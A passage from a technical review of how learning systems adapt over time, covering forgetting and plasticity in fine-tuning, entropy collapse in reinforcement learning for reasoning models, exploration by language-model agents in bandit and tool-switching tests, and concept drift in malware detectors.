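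Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite this as support for their formula, but Springer and colleagues' explanation is as much about forgetting. In controlled experiments with smaller models, the same random change to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning has to change the weights, so it erases more of what a longer-trained model knows. Smaller changes do less damage, but they also limit how much the model can learn.

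### Which remedies carry over to language models?

Later work supports the 2024 finding on small weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is standard in language model training, usually at a strength of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models with up to 4 billion parameters generally learned more from fine-tuning if their initial training had used stronger decay. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual 0.1 gave the lowest error before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks afterwards. A developer who chooses the decay strength based only on error before fine-tuning gives up some adaptability without noticing.

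Dohare and colleagues' finding on normalisation comes from a variant of batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many examples. Layer normalisation uses only the current example, and *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes it as effective against plasticity loss. It is not sufficient by itself, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed plasticity loss even though all their models used it. One reason may be that normalisation cancels out the overall size of the weights, while a training step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less, so learning slows as the weights grow. *Plasticine* (2025), a collection of tools for studying plasticity, includes a method that periodically restores each layer's weights to their initial overall size.

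Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also listed continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it. Dohare and colleagues expected little benefit from it in ordinary fine-tuning, which involves only a few tasks.

For a developer who fine-tunes a model once or twice, forgetting is a more immediate problem than losing the ability to learn, and it depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from their scores. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained in each way and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answers predicted how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less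 forgetting with reinforcement learning, and attributed this to training on the model's own answers, not to the penalty on KL divergence that developers often add.

They also found that reinforcement learning did at least as well on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that when a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions, supervised fine-tuning adapted faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits. The gap between the methods may narrow, since *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding a well-chosen KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task.

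Some apparent forgetting may also be reversible. Kotha and colleagues argued in a 2024 study, cited in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing the underlying skill.

### Entropy collapse

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems, a language model typically writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

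Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. If the model chooses the next token $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the entropy of that choice is

$$H=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the model always picks the same token. $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of options, so two equally likely tokens give $e^H=2$.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply at the start and then approached zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They found that accuracy $R$ closely followed average entropy according to

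$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0.6, accuracy would be 30 per cent with 1.5 effective options and could never exceed 40 per cent, because $e^H$ cannot fall below 1. In one test, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

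They also worked out why entropy falls. In a simplified model, one training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(y),\;\pi(y)A(y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the advantage $A(y)$ is how much better than average the choice $y$ turned out. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 90 per cent of the time and by another 10 per cent of the time. If the usual method scores better, training makes it even more common and entropy falls. If the rare method scores better, entropy rises. The usual method generally does score better, especially on easy problems, so entropy keeps falling.

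Rare methods then disappear from the training data. If the model generates a group of eight answers per problem, a method with a probability of 1 per cent appears in about 8 per cent of groups. At 0.01 per cent, it appears in fewer than one group in a thousand, so training almost never tests whether it works. The network may still be able to learn, but it no longer produces the answers it would learn from.

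Rewarding entropy did not help in Cui and colleagues' tests. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy, but reduced accuracy.

Their own remedies affect only the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes in their probabilities. They compared both with GRPO, a standard algorithm, and with "clip-higher", an existing modification that lets rare tokens gain probability faster. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

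| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

For the larger model, KL-Cov raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 21.8 to 36.8, but it made almost no difference on the easier MATH-500 benchmark. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a limited bonus to the advantage for high-entropy tokens. It found that these tokens are often words such as "because" and "however", which connect steps in an argument.

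Accuracy and entropy both change mostly at the start of training, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. The interventions are better evidence, and they show that higher entropy can help but doesn't always. The fitted relation also may not be universal. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who used other models, or trained on answers from elsewhere, saw different patterns.

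Researchers also disagree about what causes the ceiling. Some argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has from its earlier training. Cui and colleagues agree that performance hits a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they blame the loss of entropy rather than reinforcement learning itself. The gains from KL-Cov support their view that the ceiling depends on the training method, but don't settle whether the original model could already produce the better answers.

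Entropy collapse may also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe collapse were more poorly calibrated.

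## Do language-model agents keep exploring and revise their choices?

A language model can adapt to new evidence while its weights stay fixed, because its next answer depends on everything in its prompt. But in most bandit tests, language models commit early to one option and rarely check the others. Fewer tests change which option is best, and their results vary a good deal between models. In one 2026 test, the strongest model completed 87 per cent of its tasks after a hidden change, while the weakest completed 39 per cent.

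### Learning from the prompt

Suppose the caterer asks a language model every morning to choose between suppliers A and B, and the prompt lists all past orders and whether each arrived on time. The list affects the probability the model gives each possible next token, so a late delivery from A yesterday can make "B" more likely today. Austin, Suleman and Cheung call this in-context reinforcement learning in *Semantic Bandits* (2026). If the caterer deletes the list, the model chooses as it did on the first day, unless it belongs to an agent with lasting memory.

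A language-model agent does not change its weights after deployment, and how much it remembers depends on what the developer leaves in the prompt. It has no setting like $\epsilon$ or the UCB bonus that controls how much it explores, so researchers have to infer this from its choices. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) was an early test that used a cover story about a gambler who visits different casinos and plays one of two slot machines.

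### Two planets and three models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. They ran 200 simulations of 100 trials for each model in every condition. In one version of the task, each planet had gold on 25 per cent of visits. In the other, X had gold on 75 per cent of visits and Y on 25 per cent. With the least random sampling settings, the results were:

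| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal planets: switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal planets: switched after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Unequal planets: visits to the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues also calculated a rigidity index, which is 1 minus the rate of switching after a loss, excluding the early trials. With equal planets, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 except under the most random settings. With unequal planets, it was at least 0.999 for DeepSeek and 0.93 to 0.94 for GPT-4.1.

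This rigidity lost the models almost no gold, because the odds of finding it on each planet never changed. With equal planets, any sequence of choices finds gold 25 times in 100 trials on average. With unequal planets, always choosing X finds it 75 times on average, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 74.2. Each visit to Y would have lowered the expected total by half a reward, though Wang and colleagues think the models should have checked the other planet more often. The models almost always chose X first, so they might have done worse if Y had been the better planet.

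To describe the models' strategy, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule. After a visit with reward $r$ (1 for gold, 0 for none), the estimated value $V$ of that planet becomes

$$V+A\,(r-V),$$

where $A$ is the learning rate. The probability of choosing Y is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(V_Y-V_X)}},$$

so a larger $\tau$ makes the choice more deterministic. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. In nearly every condition $\tau$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed.

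Wang and colleagues interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. But even the lowest of these learning rates implies a much shorter memory than UCB1's lifetime averages. With $A=0.09$, a result loses half its weight after about seven more visits to the same planet, and with $A=0.22$ after about three. If the fit is right, the models stuck with their choices mainly because they explored so little, and old evidence had little effect.

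But the limit on $\tau$ makes the fit hard to trust. If one planet has an estimated value of 0.25 and the other 0, the fitted rule with a $\tau$ of 5 chooses the better one only 78 per cent of the time. It would switch much more often than the models did. Either the right $\tau$ is well above 5, or the models tend to repeat their last choice whatever it earned, which the rule doesn't allow for. A better fit could give quite different learning rates.

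### Why a higher temperature did not help

An obvious way to make a model explore more is to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next token. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. If a model favours X over Y by 999 to 1 at temperature 1, the odds fall to about 32 to 1 at temperature 2, and the model picks Y about 3 per cent of the time.

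A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether or not the choice would provide useful information. When one planet was better than the other and the temperature was 2, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51 per cent of losses, but also after 32 per cent of wins. It chose the better planet in only 65 per cent of trials, and its total reward fell from 74 to 50.

Some of the newly likely tokens are not valid answers. Wang and colleagues counted any answer other than X or Y as a failed trial with zero reward, and they blame Gemini's collapse on the roughly 2 per cent of its answers that were invalid. But two invalid answers in 100 trials can directly account for at most about 1.5 of the 24 lost rewards. More frequent visits to the worse planet account for about 17.

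These results may not hold for current models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 date from 2025, and the models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason before choosing. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on a stationary task with two arms and ten rounds. Models that reasoned more chose less randomly and more often tried the arm they knew less about. With reasoning set to high, o3-mini did this more than human participants did.

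### Misleading names and unreliable colleagues

A classical bandit algorithm sees only rewards, but a language model also reads the names of the arms. Austin and colleagues tested how much the names matter. In one of their scenarios, the model chose among three fields with average yields of 75, 50 and 25. The names were random codes, helpful labels ("Highest" for the best field and "Lowest" for the worst) or the same labels with the best and worst swapped. They measured regret on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best field to 1 for always choosing the worst, with ten runs per condition:

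| Model | Random codes | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB1, which cannot read the labels, scored 0.15. The yields in these runs had no noise, so trying each field once would have revealed the best one. With misleading labels, OLMo hardly ever tried every field and nearly always used the worst one.

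Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resisted the labels here, but its regret was 0.56 when it recommended clothing and the item names suggested the wrong choice. All three models are fairly small and from recent generations, and larger ones may do better.

The size and sign of the rewards also affected how much the models explored. They explored much more after a negative reward than after a positive one, even when the arms differed by the same amount. A model might therefore not react when a reward falls from 75 to 25, because 25 is still positive.

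In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the arms with two other agents. A language model had to pass arithmetic questions to either agent A, which answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, or agent B, which answered correctly 50 per cent of the time. It could see how often it had chosen each agent and how well each had done. They ran the test 30 times for 50 rounds with GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. All three models tended to settle on one agent, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and use it almost exclusively from then on.

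Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because even a model that sent 25 questions to each agent would see B score higher about one time in five. Always using B also means only five fewer correct answers per run. The early commitment is stronger evidence of poor exploration, because three or four answers are too few to tell which agent is better. The most recent of these models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, but its result at least shows that the problem was not limited to small or very old models.

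### When the best option really changes

Language models adapted poorly in early tests where the rewards actually changed. In one task in *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the rewarded arm switched in a regular pattern, and none of the models learned the pattern in 20 blocks of trials. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, on two arms whose rewards swapped once. On average, Centaur shifted only slightly away from the formerly good arm, and in some of its 32 runs it didn't respond to the swap at all.

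*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that five language models outperformed humans on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn which of four decks of cards pay best, and the good decks stay the same throughout. The study also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Most errors on that task came from continuing to apply an old rule.

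Gradual change was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave language models and 31 people a four-armed bandit task with 300 rounds. The arms' average rewards started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then changed randomly while drifting towards 50. On average, an arm lost half of its initial distance from 50 in about 42 rounds, so the arm that started best soon lost most of its lead.

The people had lower regret than the language models, UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. Reasoning brought some models close to human regret, but they still sought out uncertain arms less than people did. Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to avoid the arms they knew least about, even when the prompt asked them to think aloud. In a changing environment, those are often the arms a model hasn't tried for a long time. All the language models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

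Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, provides better evidence about recent models. Each agent handled 90 scheduling requests in one session and could use three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at any time. The working group changed from A to B after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye continued each session in three versions: B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time. The agent got no warning, and a tool that didn't work simply returned a failure. Over 16 runs, the agents completed the following shares of their tasks after turn 40:

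| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The first column shows how much of the failure was due to the change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, failed a fifth of its tasks even when nothing changed.

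All four models did worst when C began to work. Every earlier call to C had failed, and the agent's full history was still in its prompt, so belief inertia may have contributed. Some agents may also have stopped trying C. The task required little exploration, since an agent that kept using whatever had worked last, and tried another group after each failure, would have found the right tools after at most two failed calls.

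GPT-5.5 does less well on Ye's main score, which multiplies together the shares of an agent's calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, mostly because it called several groups in the same turn, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.38. An agent that always called all three groups would complete every task but score 0.11 after two changes. The extra calls add delay and expense, but they also protect the agent from hidden changes, much like a bandit learner's probes of a neglected arm.

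### Telling the agent when to switch

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. Over eight runs per model, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models gained little: MiMo-V2.5 went from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. Much of GPT-5.5's gain came from dropping redundant calls, but it also stopped missing the working group when that group was new, which it had previously done in 18 per cent of turns.

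The two stronger models could therefore follow a good switching rule, but did so only when told to. The rule suits this test unusually well because a tool fails only if its whole group has stopped working. If a good tool failed at random on one call in five, an agent following the rule would keep abandoning it. An attacker could also push the agent towards another tool by causing a single failure.

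The way a prompt describes tools can change how an agent uses them. In a second experiment, Ye described five groups of cloud storage tools either as complementary parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as complementary and about one when they were described as competing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it settled on one that didn't work.

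An agent can also respond faster if it knows what kinds of change to expect. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task with two hidden contexts that have opposite fixed rules for which response to each stimulus is correct. When the context switches, an agent that has worked out this structure needs only one unexpected result to update all its responses, while an agent that learns each stimulus separately has to relearn the responses one by one. The study reports that humans and language models behaved similarly on this task.

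### Summaries and outside tools

Developers can also change how the prompt presents the history. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their models the number of trials and the average reward for each arm. They cited earlier work in which such summaries led to better choices than a raw list of results.

In a changing environment, this kind of summary could make things worse, because a lifetime average hides the order of the results. Suppose supplier A delivers on time for 400 of its first 500 orders but only 20 of the next 50. The summary gives A an average of 76 per cent, from which the model cannot detect the fall. A list of the results for every order would show it. A summary with both the lifetime average and the average for the last 20 orders would also show it, and would keep most of the convenience.

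Another option is to let a bandit algorithm make the choice instead of the language model. Choi and colleagues used a version of UCB to choose which agent to consult, based partly on features such as how much the agents' answers differ. This improved performance on tasks in which several agents helped one another. When language models were given the same information and prompted to balance exploration and exploitation, they often did worse than choosing an agent at random.

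The selector makes the system explore, but it weights old observations the same as new ones, so it is vulnerable to belief inertia. A developer who expects the agents to change could use sliding-window UCB or a change detector instead.

In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more generally. They turned texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gave these to ordinary bandit algorithms. This was at least as accurate as having a language model choose, at a fraction of the cost. In a film recommendation task, a standard bandit algorithm did best when the reward depended on the numerical features in a simple way. A hybrid did better when the reward depended on the meaning of the text. It used a language model to predict each reward several times, then added a bonus to options whose predictions varied more. The language models were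 Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so newer ones may narrow the gap in accuracy, though probably not in cost.

### Training models to explore

Chen and colleagues tried to train better exploration into the language model itself. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Some models learned to imitate UCB from worked examples. Others learned by reinforcement, either from the bandit's rewards or from a reward for making the same choice as UCB. Chen and colleagues then tested them on 64 new bandit problems with five arms and 300 rounds. For the larger model, the results were:

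| Policy | Average reward | Chose the arm with the best record so far | Never chose the best arm after round 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 96% | 6% |
| Reinforcement from rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 5% |
| Reinforcement for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 9% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95% | 5% |
| Always the best record so far | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

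Training raised the average reward to about the level of UCB, but it also made the models greedier. Unlike the untrained model, the trained ones sometimes abandoned the best arm for good. The differences in the last column are based on few cases, since 9 per cent of 64 problems is about six and 5 per cent is about three.

The explanations that the models wrote before choosing reveal a likely cause. The model trained to match UCB usually described a bonus of

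$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_i+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried arm $i$ and $C$ is a constant. In UCB, the logarithm contains the total number of rounds, so the bonus of a neglected arm grows until the learner tries it again. In the model's version, the bonus stays the same for as long as the model neglects the arm. With $C=0.5$ and four trials, it is always 0.32, while UCB's has reached 0.60 by round 300. The model loses little by this in a stationary problem, but if an abandoned arm improves, nothing in the formula will bring the model back to it.

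### Training on tasks that change

The problems in that study never changed, so training had no reason to reward late exploration. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models on puzzles whose rules sometimes did. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80 per cent of the time. In 5 per cent of games, however, the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

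$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^k},$$

which is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. If the agent has one attempt left, it should switch once this probability passes 44 per cent, and therefore after the second failure.

The models first learned from games by a player who switched with these probabilities, and they learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure from 22 to 10 per cent and raised it after two failures from 56 to 77 per cent. This made the models more stable when the evidence was weak and more adaptable when it was strong.

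This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. When the original games included a switch to the hammer in one of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten training runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. Entropy collapse, in which a model's choices become less varied during training, creates the same difficulty.

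Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict whether a run would learn to switch from the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run had a 50 per cent chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90 per cent chance with about 80. This explains why larger groups did worse for the same total number of attempts. When 102,400 attempts are split into groups of 256, the lock has changed in only about 20 of the 400 groups, compared with about 1,280 groups when each has four attempts. One of ten runs succeeded with the large groups, compared with nine of ten with the small ones.

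More training can teach a model to switch methods even if it rarely does so at first. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. This suggests that developers could include many tasks in which a familiar method stops working, and check beforehand how often the model finds the alternative.

These experiments used models with at most 85 million parameters and tested only one kind of change, so the threshold of 35 groups will not carry over directly to large language models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. Later stages of training had made it more likely to switch after a failure, but it could not yet play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the experiment.

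## What happens to deployed security classifiers that are frozen or retrained?

Unlike a language-model agent, which can adapt through its prompt, a typical malware detector classifies each file separately and gives the same file the same classification until its developers retrain it. Frozen detectors lose accuracy because legitimate software changes over time and malware authors alter their programs to avoid detection. Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it needs correct labels, which are expensive and often arrive late. A retrained detector can also miss malware that the previous version caught.

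### What can drift

Let $x$ be the features of an app, such as the permissions it requests, and let $y$ be its label, malware or harmless. Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) separates virtual drift, where $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same, from real drift, where $P(y\mid x)$ changes. If a new version of Android leads all developers to request different permissions, that may be only virtual drift. If harmless apps start requesting permission to send text messages, which used to be a strong sign of malware, that is real drift. Both kinds often happen at once.

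The share of apps that are malware can also change, and this alone alters how strongly a feature indicates malware. Suppose half of all malware sends text messages, compared with 5 per cent of harmless apps. If 10 per cent of apps are malware, an app that sends texts has a 53 per cent chance of being malware. If the share of malware doubles to 20 per cent, that chance rises to 71 per cent, although neither kind of app has changed.

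Malware authors deliberately cause real drift when they make their programs look harmless. This evasion is hard to separate from natural drift in historical data because new malware families appear for both reasons.

### Why random tests hide the decay

Researchers used to test most malware detectors by cross-validation. They divided a collection of apps into, say, ten random parts, trained the detector on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had been the test set. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts members of almost every family in the training data. A deployed detector has to deal with families that didn't exist when it was trained.

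In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) trained existing malware detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of the next two years. The full dataset contained 129,728 apps, about 10 per cent of them malware. They set three rules for a realistic test: all training apps must be older than all test apps, the malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

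They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The share of malware in the test affects the F1 score even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of malware and 2 per cent of harmless apps. Its F1 score is 0.81 if 10 per cent of the test apps are malware, and 0.89 if 90 per cent are.

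To summarise decay in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under the curve of monthly scores, divided by the length of the period. If $f_k$ is the score in month $k$ of $N$, this is

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}.$$

DREBIN, a linear classifier, scored 0.91 in the random test but only 0.58 over the two years. MaMaDroid, which analyses how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99, in a test where 86 per cent of the apps were malware. A deep neural network that used DREBIN's features did best over the two years, at 0.64, although DREBIN was better for the first few months. Random testing therefore hid the decay and gave a misleading ranking of the detectors.

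### Do newer detectors decay less?

Time-ordered tests can mislead too. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow all of these rules. All five scored higher on the same dataset. One likely reason is that apps in that dataset counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged them, compared with four in the other dataset. The higher threshold would leave out malware that is hard to recognise.

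Measured decay also depends on how apps are dated. Many studies, including that of Pendlebury and colleagues, use a timestamp inside the app's file, which can be much earlier than its release. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The detectors looked stable under these timestamps, but all five decayed through 2017 and the first half of 2018 when apps were dated by when a crawler found them in app stores. The earlier figures may therefore understate how fast detectors decay. Chow and colleagues also found that a detector's scores depend on the year of its training data, an effect they call "temporal luck".

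With these cautions, the newest results still show decay, though its size varies. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested detectors on Windows malware from June 2023 to December 2024. The F1 score of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 in the first quarter of the test data to 0.905 in the last. AsmRAG, which looks up similar code in a library of known samples, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. On Android, *Moirae* (2026) reports much larger losses. CL-Malware, an existing detector, was 92 per cent accurate on apps from 2017 and 62 per cent accurate on apps from 2021. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that classifiers that sort malware into families also do much worse on later samples than in random tests.

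Moirae uses language-model agents to analyse an app's behaviour without training on malware samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent over the five years, but by 2021 it missed about 23 per cent of malware. This was partly because some malicious behaviour never occurred while the agents were running the app. *MARD* (2026), which also uses language-model agents, reports an F1 above 0.84 throughout a similar test.

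These results are promising, but the comparison may favour the language models. The older detectors in the Moirae test learned only from apps released up to 2016. Language models in use in 2026 were generally trained on text from well after 2021, which may include descriptions of the malware in the test. A fair test would use only apps released after the language model's training data ends. The MARD study also reports 71 per cent accuracy for CL-Malware, one of the older detectors, on apps from 2021, while the Moirae study reports 62 per cent. This gap suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal here too.

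### Four ways to respond to drift

An operator can leave a detector frozen, retrain it on a schedule, retrain it when an alarm signals drift, or let it refuse to decide on unfamiliar inputs and send them to analysts. Pendlebury and colleagues compared all of these except the alarm over their two test years. The last column of the table converts their counts into working days, using their figure of 80 apps a day for what an average company can label by hand:

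| Policy | DREBIN's score | MaMaDroid's score | Apps for analysts to examine | Days of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave frozen | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse uncertain cases | 0.72 | 0.28 | 10,283 (DREBIN); 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 129; 45 |
| Retrain monthly on the most uncertain 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 709 | 9 |
| Retrain monthly on the most uncertain 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 7,189 | 90 |
| Retrain monthly on everything | 0.82 | 0.68 | 71,988 | 900 |

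Labelling only the 1 per cent of apps that DREBIN classified with the least certainty gave more than half the benefit of labelling every app. These apps lie near the boundary between the two classes, so their labels show where the boundary should move. But even when retrained with every label, DREBIN stayed well below the 0.91 from the random test, because each month brings malware unlike any from earlier months.

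Pendlebury and colleagues had DREBIN quarantine any app it classified with confidence below a threshold, which they set so that three quarters of incorrect predictions would fall below it. This helped DREBIN about as much as labelling 1 per cent of apps, but it left analysts with over 14 times as many apps to examine. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) names two systems built on the same principle, Transcend and Transcendent. Quarantine gives developers more time, but it doesn't improve the detector unless they retrain it on the analysts' verdicts.

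Letting a detector abstain also fails when the detector is confidently wrong. The frozen MaMaDroid missed 5,689 malicious apps and abstained on only 3,595 apps in total, so at least 2,094 of the missed apps would have got through even if every abstention had fallen on one of them. For the same reason, uncertainty is a poor guide to which apps are worth labelling. If the detector confidently classifies a new malware family as harmless, analysts may never see it.

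An operator can improve a frozen detector by changing the mix of its training data. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10 to 50 per cent, its score rose from 0.32 to 0.53. The number of malicious apps it missed fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

### Retraining when an alarm sounds

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested whether a drift alarm can make most retraining unnecessary. They sorted the samples of five Android malware families by date into batches of 50. They trained a new classifier on every batch in the scheduled version and used only the classifier trained on the first batch in the frozen version.

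Their alarms use only the features of the samples, so they need no labels. One groups the samples into clusters and goes off if the clusters suddenly become more or less distinct. Another learns the normal range of one batch and measures how many samples in later batches fall outside it. A third, an established statistical test, estimates whether two successive batches could have come from the same distribution.

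A small neural network averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy when frozen, 96.7 per cent when retrained on every batch, and 94.8 per cent when retrained only after the clustering method raised an alarm. Retraining only after alarms kept 87 per cent of the accuracy gained by retraining on every batch, while avoiding more than 58 per cent of the retraining. Berruz Chungata and colleagues report that the method that counts unusual samples generally did even better.

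The real saving is probably smaller. The classifiers had to tell two malware families apart, rather than tell malware from harmless apps, and only one of the families changed over time. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test data, because each batch was too small to set some aside, and they describe the results as an upper bound rather than a realistic deployment. They chose the alarm thresholds using the same data, whereas an operator would have to choose them before seeing future data.

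An alarm that compares each batch only with the previous one may miss slow drift, whether natural or caused by a patient attacker, because the change between any two consecutive batches is small.

### Labels arrive late

Feedback on a malware detector's decisions may take months to arrive, whereas the bandit learner gets it immediately. Antivirus programs often change their verdicts on new files, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that these verdicts settle only after about a year. They ended their dataset in 2016 partly for this reason. They also left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13 per cent of the collection they drew from. A company that retrains every month has to use newer, less reliable labels, and it can't leave out the disputed apps.

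The volume of new malware is also a problem. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, cite a figure of about 450,000 new samples a day. A company whose analysts label 80 samples a day could check about one in 5,600.

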